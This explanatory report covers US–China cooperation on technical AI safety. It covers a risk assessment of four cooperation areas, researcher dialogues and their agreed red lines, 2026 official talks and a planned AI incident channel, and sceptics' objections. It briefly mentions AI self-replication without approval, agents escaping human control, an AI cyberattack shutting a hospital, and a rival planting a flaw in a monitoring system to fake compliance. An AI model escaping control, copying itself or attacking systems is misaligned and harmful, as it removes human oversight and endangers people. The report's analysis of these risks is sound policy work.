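
Bucknall and colleagues ask which areas of technical AI safety rivals could work on together with the least risk. They assess four areas for the risk that cooperation could advance the world's most capable AI, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Example | A main concern |
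|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's chips and security |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting incidents | A country may steer the rules to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared software for safety research | Developers could also use it to build stronger models |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help to make a weapon | The test may reveal secret knowledge about weapons |

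Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. A method for confirming how much compute a developer used doesn't help anyone use compute better, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Both areas still carry risks. For example, a rival could hide a weakness in a jointly developed monitoring system and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

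These ratings cover broad areas, so the answer for a particular project can depend on its details. Two countries could agree on how to protect a model's parameters from theft without revealing their own security systems. They could also agree on when to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge while keeping the test questions secret. The ratings are based on reasoning about each area and on historical examples, because there has been little official cooperation to measure.

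Efficiency research, which is not among the four areas, would do badly on the first two criteria. Some safety research makes models more useful as a side effect. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The purpose of efficiency research is to get more capability from the same compute, so removing that gain would leave nothing worth sharing. Whether a shared method helps one side more depends on which side lacked it and which has the chips to use it.

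Sharing a method is much less risky when it is already public. Deliberate sharing by governments would therefore matter mainly for unpublished methods, which a leading developer has the most reason to keep secret.

### What researchers already do together

Most joint work on AI safety and governance happens outside government. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes several long-running efforts. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of privately funded talks on AI and security since 2019. They also published a glossary that gives both American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. The glossary is a modest result, but two governments that want to report incidents to each other will need to understand each other's terms.

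Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has met five times since October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, researchers from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare rules for the most capable models.

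Li argues that this work survived the political freeze because the risks are common to both countries, no mature international body assesses them, and many of the researchers know each other. Private funding also helped because it continued after a change of president. He also admits that the results seldom reach American policymakers. The people who attend the dialogues and those who advise Congress on competition with China mostly work in separate circles. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes Western researchers less sure that their Chinese counterparts are speaking for themselves.

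His claim that cooperation has intensified rests mainly on meetings and joint statements. These show that the researchers can agree on what is dangerous, but they are little evidence that a developer in either country has tested a model differently or delayed a release as a result.

### Official talks since 2024

The United States and China held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States turned away from international AI rules under President Trump. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

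Talks resumed in 2026, when American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, but the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents count or what each side must tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

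China's Foreign Ministry called the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global AI governance, but wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both countries could benefit from working on these subjects without telling each other how to train a better model.

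Bessent went a little further in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be deliberate but limited technical sharing. The easier areas that Bucknall and colleagues identify would include general rules on when and how to test, but not the most sensitive test questions. It is unclear whether the round due by November has taken place.

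Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they warn each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. A likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

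### The sceptics' case

The main objection to sharing is that the leader has something to lose and the follower has no reason to accept being behind. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead in AI with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is behind but still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship now allows. His description of China matches the case in Stafford and Trager's model where the gap is small enough that the laggard prefers to race.

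Sceptics can also argue that a government that reports an incident may reveal what its models can do or how it monitors them, and that the other side may exploit this information. Triolo says that the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The two sides could also easily keep such a channel open but seldom use it.

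These arguments are strong against a pact in which China gives up advanced AI and against handing over secret training methods, but weaker against warnings and common testing rules, which don't require either side to accept second place. McGuire himself says dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States shared its ideas on nuclear locks with the Soviet Union because it was safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. A warning that an AI agent is out of control could be useful for the same reason, even between governments that agree on little else.
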